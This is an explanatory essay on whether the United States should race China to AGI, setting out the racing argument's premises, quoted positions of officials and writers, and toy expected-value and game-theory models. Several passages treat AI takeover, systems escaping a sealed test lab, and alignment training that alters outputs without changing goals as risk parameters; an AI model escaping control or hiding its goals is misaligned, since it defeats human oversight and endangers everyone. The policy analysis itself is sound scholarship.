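# Should the United States race China to AGI? The assumptions that decide the dispute

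## What is the case for racing to AGI, and who rejects it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in essentially all cognitive tasks. Many companies are trying to build it. Some American officials, company heads and writers argue that the United States should build AGI as fast as it can, because otherwise China will build it first. Others answer that such a race would end in war or in AI systems escaping human control.

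Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers think it could follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could design better systems, which could then design even better ones. A very fast version of this loop is usually called an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

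An AI takeover, also called loss of control, happens when AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom required that the lead be enough for "complete world domination", which is much more than military superiority.

Racing means setting AI policy mainly to reach AGI before a rival, and accepting some loss of safety to do so. A racing government refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Holding back means not racing, which can mean a slower pace, a pause, or development only under agreed safety rules. A country whose firms move quickly because AI sells well is not racing in this sense.

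People who argue about racing usually disagree about several things at once, so it helps to look for the cruxes. A crux is a claim that someone's conclusion depends on, so changing their mind about it would change the conclusion. Suppose a couple disagree about whether to drive to the airport or take the train. He wants to drive because he thinks the road is clear, but he would take the train if the radio reported a ten-mile queue, so the state of the road is a crux for him. They may also disagree about which journey is more comfortable, but that isn't a crux if neither would switch because of it.

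### The four premises

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are philosophers who oppose racing, but they set out the case for it with some care before attacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four premises in it:

1. AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
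3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The timing matters because a head start today helps little if AGI is half a century away. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

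The case for racing depends mostly on the claim that AGI would give the state that controls it a decisive advantage. Supporters argue that AGI could do most or all of the work that people do, and that large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up science and the economy enormously. The state that controlled them would then turn its wealth and inventions into weapons that no rival could match. An intelligence explosion would shorten every step, so a small lead in AI might grow into a huge one before the other side could respond. However, a state that built AGI and then lost control of it would gain no advantage.

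People who fear a rival's victory usually fear permanent dictatorship, in which an authoritarian state uses its advantage to entrench its rule at home and extend it abroad. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology. But the premise doesn't depend on permanent dictatorship, because any hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat to American security, however it treated its own citizens.

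If all four premises hold, racing looks like the better choice whatever China does. It wins the United States the advantage if China holds back, and at least avoids handing China the advantage if China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as the central tenet of the view they oppose. But the conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that the dangers racing adds are smaller than the danger it averts. So the two philosophers can grant the first four for the sake of argument and still say that the United States should not race.

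Supporters of racing argue that the added danger is modest and that delay could do harm. AGI might cure diseases and raise incomes, so delaying it could mean more deaths and lower welfare. Research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend, may also depend on having powerful systems to study and to use as research assistants. If so, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too and add little safety.

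### American interests and the good of the world

The argument so far concerns only the interests of the United States. The claim that racing would be best for the world further assumes that an American victory would be much better for humanity than the alternatives. Someone might defend this assumption by saying that a liberal democracy is less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, or would use that advantage to spread liberal democracy.

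The claim about national interest could be true even if the moral claim is false. If the United States came to dominate every other country, Brazilians and Indians might lose a great deal that would be left out of an American cost-benefit analysis. A takeover, by contrast, would be a disaster by either standard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the claim about national interest because it is less demanding, and they think their objections also apply to the moral version.

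### Who has argued for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing to AGI in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to argue that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he thought a lead of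 one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Even a lead of months might suffice if the intelligence explosion were fast enough. He thought nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable the rest of its arsenal.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap of decades does on a battlefield, but it doesn't show that AI would open such a gap. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on his own forecast of how quickly automated research would produce working weapons. He admitted that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

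He advised Americans to expect a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort" as a planning assumption. He rated Chinese models in 2024 as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI. But he argued that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and that it could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories.

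He hoped racing would give the United States a lead of about two years, part of which it could spend on safety. He acknowledged that the country might have to slow down for about six months at a critical moment. He proposed that Washington offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits once American victory was certain, and called the hope for a safety treaty before then "fanciful".

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a milder plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to any country that supported it, until even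 its worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance, so he concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. He called the strategy his "current guess". By September 2026 he was urging the industry to slow down, Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

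In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime collaboration between government and industry that produced the first atomic bombs. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, and the commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, found no specific investment strategies in the commission's report. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to be "the first mover" on AGI. He said the government would pursue this through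 contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", though neither phrase mentions AGI.

### Trump's position in late 2026

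On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should do so or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang also report that he worried about giving up the American lead and thought winning would itself help with the technology's risks.

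He repeated the slogan that month at the United Nations General Assembly, where he rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI" and put the United States ahead of China "by a lot", according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. At a White House event at the end of September, he doubted that anyone could come second and said a country would either win or lose. The Russian outlet MK.ru noted in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) that he gave no dates or terms for the contest. This is the premise of decisive advantage, without an explanation of how winning would produce that advantage. Anyone who accepts it would reject a slowdown that risks second place, however much the slowdown improved safety.

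Trump has accepted some checks on AI. In late September he and the heads of the largest technology companies signed an agreement that provides for internal monitoring of models, independent audits and board committees. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said superintelligence could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*.

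On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and promised to manage its "bad elements". Accounts differ on what he opposed. The Daily Jagran, in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which would mean international rules. Business Standard, in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, reports the phrase as "robust regulation", which would also include strong American rules.

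Days before the summit, his administration had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several other countries. So American policy at the end of 2026 has both features of racing, light rules at home and obstacles for the rival. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had asked for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote.

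### The opponents

Opponents of racing fall into three main groups, and many people belong to more than one. Some think that nobody can win, because a hurried race would most likely end with AI taking control; the physicist Max Tegmark, replying to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), called it a "suicide race". Others deny that China is racing to AGI, and Rendall and colleagues say that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. Still others doubt that a lead would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival only slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The same evidence would not persuade all three groups. Proof that developers could control AGI would remove the objection about AI takeover, but people who think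 China is not racing would still see no need to race.

### An AGI race and ordinary technological competition

Few of these opponents want the United States to fall behind in technology generally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a race from other competition by whether it has a finish line. Countries compete over economic output, but there is no "GDP race", since no level of output ends the contest. In a contest over AGI, a decisive strategic advantage would be the finish line. Without one, the country in second place would be worse off than it would like, but it could catch up later, and the rest of the world could together resist the leader.

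Aschenbrenner, who favors racing, makes much the same distinction. He wrote that American leadership in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles is highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because strength elsewhere can make up for a gap. He thinks superintelligence is the exception. So the two camps can agree about nearly every other technology, and about much of AI. Tegmark wants the United States to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, provided that they meet national safety standards. He would hold back AGI until its developers could show that they can control it.

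Countries can also compete for different kinds of lead in AI. American companies have the strongest models on most benchmarks, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* (2026) that China could still gain enormous leverage by making capable AI cheap, open and ubiquitous. A government worried about that would want power stations, wide adoption and good open models, none of which requires it to reach AGI first. In the same article, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that China "very much" sees a race, but she was referring to a race to become the leading force in AI, which is compatible with China not racing to AGI.

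Most American official language could describe either a race to AGI or a contest to keep a technological edge. Trump uses "superintelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general, so when he claims that the United States leads in it, he isn't referring specifically to systems far beyond human ability. Chip controls are also ambiguous, since a government that only wanted to keep its technological edge might impose them too. The commission was more explicit in 2024, when it recommended racing to reach AGI.

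## Which assumptions decide whether racing is the better choice?

Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* on an online forum in October 2024, and readers argued with him in the comments. One of them listed most of the assumptions on which the dispute depends.

### Tegmark's essay and the comment on it

Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He thought the contest for AGI was a suicide race because people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argued that most of the work companies call alignment trains language models not to say harmful things, which a system can learn without changing its goals. He expected the first AGI to be a hybrid that connects a language model to memory, code compilers and other tools, and he thought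 research on controlling hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he would say it was lying, because a company that lost the race would much prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control.

He proposed instead that each country set AI safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. He put the failure rate for an approved jet engine at below 0.0001% per hour, and he wanted the makers of AGI to give similar numerical guarantees. Until they could, people would use tool AI, which he thought could do almost everything that currently excites them about AI. He argued that AGI would add little for now, so it would be worth waiting another couple of decades if making it safe took that long.

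The reader replied that racing could still make sense for the United States even if it carried a substantial risk of takeover, especially if the country considered only its own interests. The best strategy would depend on how likely a takeover is, how bad it would be for the United States if China got controllable AGI first, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. If Washington were highly confident that China would pursue AGI anyway, racing might be the best choice even if takeover were highly likely. The reader thought Tegmark had made little headway on the chance of takeover or on what China would do, and added some further questions:

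- How far can two countries cooperate while they compete? The United States and the Soviet Union managed it several times.
- Does the size of the leader's lead change the chance of takeover, for instance by giving the leader room to develop AGI carefully?
- Is a takeover less likely if one country builds AGI than if another does?
- Does a bigger gap make a deal more likely, because the leader has more leverage or because a close follower would refuse one?
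- Who in each country actually makes the decisions? "The US" and "China" are simplifications.

In the thread, a reader called Akash asked Tegmark what he would recommend if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible. Tegmark replied that it was a mistake to think either country would hold back only because of an agreement. He argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting one of its own country's companies build something that would take away its power. Each would therefore stop its own developers, and the two would then have a common interest in stopping everyone else's. If leaders hadn't yet seen this, he blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign like those that once defended tobacco and leaded petrol.

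This doesn't really answer Akash, who had asked about a China whose leaders had already decided otherwise. Another reader explained that leaders may accept some chance of losing control of AGI if they think the alternative is a takeover by the other side. A country could also impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. This reader thought Tegmark's argument could work if each side trusted the other to apply its standards everywhere, but that takes international cooperation as well as self-interest. It could also work if everyone knew that AGI was very likely uncontrollable, but that is what people disagree about.

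Tegmark's prediction about China therefore depends on how likely Chinese leaders think takeover is. If the true chance is 50% but they think it is 2%, they have little reason to stop.

### A simple model

A small model can turn the comment into numbers. It is only an illustration with made-up values, which neither Tegmark nor the commenter proposed. Rate each outcome by how good it is for the United States:

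- AI takeover: 0
- Chinese-controlled AGI: 0.2
- No AGI: 0.9
- American-controlled AGI: 1

Let p be the chance of a takeover if anyone builds AGI, and q the chance that China builds AGI if the United States holds back. Suppose the United States has a 0.8 chance of building AGI first if it races.

If the United States races, someone is sure to build AGI. People keep control of it with probability 1 − p, and in that case it belongs to the United States 80% of the time and to China 20% of the time. So the value of racing is

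(1 − p) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.84(1 − p).

If the United States holds back, there is a 1 − q chance that nobody builds AGI, which is worth 0.9. Otherwise China builds it, which is worth 0.2 if China keeps control and nothing if it doesn't. So the value of holding back is

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q(1 − p).

Rearranging these shows that racing is better when

q > (0.06 + 0.84p) / (0.7 + 0.2p).

If the chance of takeover is 30%, racing is worth 0.588. Holding back is worth 0.71 if China has a 25% chance of building AGI on its own, and 0.33 if China has a 75% chance. The United States should therefore hold back if China's chance is below about 41% and race if it is above that.

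| Chance of takeover if anyone builds AGI (p) | Value of racing | Racing is better if China's chance of building AGI (q) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

So the commenter was right that a high risk of takeover doesn't settle whether to race. Even at p = 0.8, the United States does better by racing if it is at least 85% sure that China would build AGI anyway. If China is certain to build AGI, the world runs the risk of takeover whatever the United States does, and holding back gives up the chance that the United States will be in control if things go well.

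Both options are terrible in that case. With p at 0.8 and China certain to build, racing is worth 0.17 and holding back is worth 0.04. *China won't win the AI race*, a forum post, grants that someone who chooses the parameters carefully can get a "sloppy" argument for racing if coordination is impossible. But it says anyone who accepts the argument should deeply regret the race and try to coordinate a way out of it, and it complains that this attitude is missing.

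Calling the contest a suicide race assumes that takeover is practically certain, and Tegmark's conclusion follows if it is. At p = 1 racing is worth nothing, and holding back is better unless China is certain to build AGI. At p = 0.99 the United States would have to be more than 99% sure that China would build AGI before racing made sense. But plenty of people who take the risk of takeover seriously put it at 10% or 50%, and they can't reach Tegmark's conclusion from that risk alone. They may still agree with him because they think China would probably hold back, but they need evidence for that.

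The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, wrote in a reply to Aschenbrenner that an AGI race with China makes sense only if it "can actually be won". That condition is also too strict if it means that victory must be likely. At p = 0.5, the United States ends up with AGI under its control only 40% of the time, but racing is still the better choice if q is above 0.6.

Tegmark told another reader that he had not yet heard a version of the "but China" argument that made sense to someone who believed the race was a suicide race. The model supports him except in the extreme case where China is certain to build AGI. It also shows why he and his critics keep failing to address each other's arguments, since hardly any of the critics believe the race is a suicide race.

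Some developers expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory and test it there before they let it do anything. For them, p is only the chance that it escapes during testing, which might be small even if releasing it would be disastrous. Another commenter in the thread thought that warning these developers about AGI could make them race harder to get a specimen to study before their enemies had one, unless they came to believe that it could escape.

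### How much each assumption matters

The other numbers in the model are just as open to dispute. The next table keeps the chance of takeover at 30% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Racing is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Chinese-controlled AGI is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2 | 0.53 |
| A racing US comes first half the time instead of 80% | 0.63 |
| American-controlled AGI is worth 0.6 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
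| No AGI is worth 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.20 |
| No AGI is worth 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0 (racing is always better) |

How bad Chinese AGI would be is central to many arguments about racing, but it matters less here than one might expect. Tripling its value from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the threshold by only 12 points, and doesn't move it at all when the chance of takeover is 10%. In that case the threshold is 20%, which is also the chance that China wins if the United States races. At the threshold, Chinese-controlled AGI is therefore equally likely whether or not the United States races, so its value doesn't affect the comparison. Its value matters more at q = 0.5 or q = 0.9, where holding back makes a Chinese victory much more likely.

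The value of a world without AGI makes the largest difference, and the commenter left it out. If that value is 0.5, the expected benefits of AGI exceed the expected loss from a takeover, so the United States should build it even if China never would, unless p is above 0.5.

Tegmark's case for tool AI is in effect an argument for placing a high value on a world without AGI. If tool AI can cure diseases and make both countries rich, such a world loses little by waiting. He also wrote that his plan would leave both powers better off than if either one dominated the planet. Some readers doubted it. One thought AGI was very unlikely to add so little if tool AI excluded language models and the agents built on them, and couldn't see where a model like OpenAI's o1-preview would fit. Nobody knew how to give strong numerical guarantees about that model, so a strict standard might ban it. Tegmark told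 a different critic that his definition covers only AI that people can control, so a system without such a guarantee wouldn't meet the standard. The value of a world without AGI therefore depends on how much useful AI would meet the standard, and 0.9 would be too high if the standard excluded most of the AI products people now use.

The model also assigns the highest value to American-controlled AGI, which assumes that the winner keeps its advantage. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what good it does to beat China by a year or two and then stand by while it catches up. The United States would soon share the world with another AGI power, a much less attractive outcome than an unchallenged lead. If that outcome is worth 0.6, the threshold at a 30% risk rises to 0.71. People who want to race should therefore be able to explain what the United States would do with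 its lead. Aschenbrenner's answer was to spend part of it on safety and offer China a deal from a position of strength.

Winning the race is valuable only if it leaves the United States better off than some other strategy would have. Finishing ahead of China does not guarantee that. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum essay from May 2025, argues that an arms race can leave both countries worse off in absolute terms even if one of them gains power over the other.

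People may also seem to disagree about dictatorship when they only disagree about takeover. A reader called Noosphere89 wrote under Tegmark's essay that people who are very worried about losing control of AI tend to think permanent authoritarianism much less likely. Another reader answered that the two camps might agree about authoritarianism, because it can only happen if people keep control of AI in the first place:

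P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, given that people keep control) × P(people keep control).

Suppose two people both think that AGI under human control would have a 60% chance of leading to permanent authoritarianism. One puts the chance of AI takeover at 10%, so her overall estimate for authoritarianism is 54%. The other puts it at 80%, so his is 12%. They will sound as if they disagree about the Chinese Communist Party, even though they agree about what it would do with AGI.

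Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even someone who thought dictatorship much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Both countries could develop tool AI instead and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons. This is the best outcome for nearly everyone in the discussion, but the United States can only hold back and hope that China does too.

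### If a race is more dangerous than a Chinese project

So far we have assumed that the chance of takeover is the same whoever builds AGI and however quickly they build it. Opponents of racing usually reject this, because they expect two countries in a hurry to cut corners on safety. Suppose that China, without an American rival, would take its time and run only a 10% risk of takeover. Suppose also that China is certain to build AGI if the United States holds back, which is the assumption most favourable to racing.

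Holding back is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If r is the risk of takeover in a race, racing is worth 0.84(1 − r), which falls below 0.18 once r passes about 79%. So holding back can be the better choice even when China is certain to go ahead. But racing would have to raise the risk from 10% to more than about 79%, and hardly anyone thinks it adds that much.

The required gap in risk is smaller, and so easier to believe, if Chinese AGI is less bad. If its value is 0.6 instead of 0.2, holding back is better once the race's risk of takeover exceeds about 41%. The gap also shrinks if China might stop. With the value at 0.2 and a 50% chance that China builds AGI, holding back is better once the race's risk exceeds about 36%. A person who thinks a race would raise the risk of takeover from 10% to 45% could reasonably favor either choice, depending on their view of China.

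The commenter's claim that racing could be best even when takeover is highly likely therefore holds only if either a race is not much more dangerous than a Chinese project or Chinese-controlled AGI would be almost as bad as a takeover. This condition is easier to meet if the United States would be more careful than China, as many American supporters of racing believe. The model leaves out the possibility that an American race would make China more likely to build AGI.

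### A more detailed estimate

The pseudonymous writer niplav had already attempted this calculation in July 2024, three months before Tegmark's essay. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. niplav wrote about "transformative AI", a broader term for AI that changes the world as much as AGI might, and was surprised that the simulation favored racing.

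niplav's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a future in which an international consortium builds the technology without time pressure. These were the average inputs:

| Who builds it | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| US, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, unhurried | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 |

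Racing scored 0.754 and not racing 0.722. The difference is small mainly because niplav had an unusually favourable view of a future led by China. One reason was that niplav thought life in China today was not so bad for an average citizen. Another was that if most of the value of the future lies in what humanity does over millions of years, it may not matter much which country was in charge at the start.

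With these numbers, China is certain to build the technology if the United States merely declines to race, so takeover risk again loses most of its effect. In a footnote, niplav gave a personal estimate of about 55% for the chance of catastrophe, far above the 10% in the simulation. If 55% is used for every country, racing is still slightly ahead, at 0.40 against 0.38.

The United States could also try to persuade China to join the international consortium. If this had a 10% chance of working, racing would still be slightly better, but at 20% trying to persuade China would be better. niplav tried only these two values and so reported 20% as the chance needed. The average inputs put the break-even point at about 12%.

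However, the simulation has a flaw that makes racing look worse than it should. niplav assumed that China was about a year behind, but drew each country's date for reaching AGI independently from a range spanning decades. In one run, the United States might succeed in 2060 and China in 2034. Because of these independent draws, the United States wins only about 53% of the races. niplav acknowledged the problem, and a reader suggested drawing one date for the United States and placing China about a year later, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time. This would raise the value of racing to about 0.82, so trying to persuade China would be justified only if it had at least about a 38% chance of working.

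The answer changes again if China might hold back without joining anything. Suppose that a world where neither country builds the technology is worth 0.9 on niplav's scale. With the original dates, the United States should hold back if there is more than an 18% chance that China would do the same. With the corrected dates, the chance must be above about 55%. niplav thought such calculations were useful because people have to state their numbers to make them, and the two sides can see from these what they would have to argue about. But readers could find inputs to justify whichever side they started on.

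### The national interest and the interest of humanity

All of this depends on whose interests the values represent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race to superintelligence but gives an example in which a rational state would build it anyway. In the example, the United States is on the verge of developing superintelligence. It thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the system and a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't.

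In the example, a state cares most about its own survival, so being at China's mercy is as bad for the United States as losing control of superintelligence. Because a Chinese project would end in one or the other, holding back carries a 20% chance of the worst outcome. Building carries only a 10% chance, so the United States builds.

To someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, a Chinese project is a threat only if China loses control of it. If China's chance of losing control is also 10%, the risk of extinction is 20% × 10% = 2% if the United States holds back and 10% if it builds. Holding back is therefore safer for humanity unless China's chance of losing control is above 50%.

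Most people would count Chinese dominance as a serious loss, not just extinction. By building, the United States adds 8 percentage points to the risk of extinction and removes an 18% chance that China gains control of superintelligence and dominates everyone else. If we ignore the other outcomes, building is the better choice if Chinese dominance is more than about 44% as bad as extinction. The state Katzke and Futerman describe treats the two as equally bad. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible, but that people could still live decent lives and perhaps regain their freedom, might put it at 20%.

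The example also favors racing because it puts the United States so far ahead that nobody can beat it, whereas the model above gives China a 20% chance of winning. With the example's 10% and 20%, that model makes the two options exactly equal.

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation, since no nation can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman agree, but reply that a state may still gamble with human survival if it faces a likelier threat to its own. A selfish government counts extinction as a disaster, but it values other outcomes differently from a citizen of the world. Above all, it considers its own subjugation as bad as extinction.

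The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and don't rely on it. They argue that a race would be so dangerous for both countries that their governments should prefer mutual restraint out of self-interest.

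The value of an American victory also depends on the viewpoint. A Brazilian might think that American-controlled AGI would be worse than no AGI, because it would leave Brazil dependent on Washington forever. Suppose she values American-controlled AGI at 0.8 and Chinese-controlled AGI at 0.5, and keeps no AGI at 0.9. At a 30% risk of takeover, she would want the United States to race only if China's chance of building AGI were above about 69%, compared with 41% for the American. Someone in Taiwan, however, might value Chinese-controlled AGI below 0.2. Considering people outside the United States often makes racing look worse, but this depends on which people are considered and what they expect from each country.

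## Does the answer change once China reacts to what the US does?

The simple model above gives China a fixed chance of building AGI if the United States holds back. But each government watches the other and may change its plans. Game theory studies choices like this, where each player's best move depends on what the other does. People who disagree about racing often have different games in mind.

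### Two games

People who think a race is inevitable usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the case for racing. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

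| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, which makes it the "dominant" strategy. China can reason the same way, so both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

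In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Another name for it is a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either of them would rather chase a rabbit if he expected the other to wander off. Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
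| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, racing is still better, by 1 to 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, since neither country could gain by changing its choice alone. (The table that Katzke and Futerman printed matches this one only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. In the usual order, holding back would be better whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.)

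If its rival holds back, a country does better by racing in a prisoner's dilemma, but by holding back too in a trust dilemma. In both games, a country's worst outcome is to hold back while its rival races, so people can agree on how terrible a Chinese victory would be and still disagree about which game the US and China are playing.

### The argument for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argued in December 2024 that the premises behind racing imply a trust dilemma. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the project. If China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.

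The same premises make a loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves extremely quickly at the end of the race, since rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. But if AI improves that quickly, developers have very little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stop working.

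Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. They could carry out a coup much more easily than anyone can today. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve the democracy it was supposed to defend.

This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who relied on both a decisive advantage and an intelligence explosion. However, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if there is a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval. That doesn't follow, because people often accept a small risk of disaster for a large enough prize. They need to estimate how high the risk must be before both countries would prefer restraint.

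*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that a philosophy teacher wrote in 2026, derives one. Let p be the chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it. Let W be how much better it is to win than to live in a world without AGI, and D how much worse a takeover is than that world. Against a rival that holds back, racing is better when

(1 − p)W > pD, which means p < W / (W + D).

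If a takeover is as bad as victory is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the risk of takeover is below 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a takeover is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post treats the 9-to-1 ratio as conservative because a takeover would probably mean extinction. It notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so they should see a trust dilemma if they accept that ratio.

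The values in the simple model happen to give the same ratio, since victory gains 0.1 over a world without AGI and takeover loses 0.9. With these values, the United States faces a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of takeover is below 10%. If a world without AGI is worth only 0.5, it faces one whenever the risk is below 50%. So people who expect little from tool AI should be more inclined to see a prisoner's dilemma.

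One reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as a takeover would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. The reader added that a leader who expects to die of old age might hope superintelligence would prevent it. The author replied that government leaders probably don't think about life extension when they make these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

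### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, the United States should hold back only if it is confident enough that China will too. Let c be the chance that China holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10c, and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c), or 1 + c. Holding back is better when

10c > 1 + c, which means c > 1/9.

The United States should therefore hold back even if it thinks China is 85% likely to race. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this threshold, but they rely on the idea behind it when they argue that even far from perfect checks on an agreement could make cooperation possible.

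The one-in-nine threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on illustrative payoffs. In these, holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race, while mutual restraint is eight points better than racing alone. Someone who thinks that a race gives the United States a fair chance of winning, but that falling behind means permanent subjugation, might value holding back alone at −20 instead of 0. The United States would then need to be about 72% sure that China would hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

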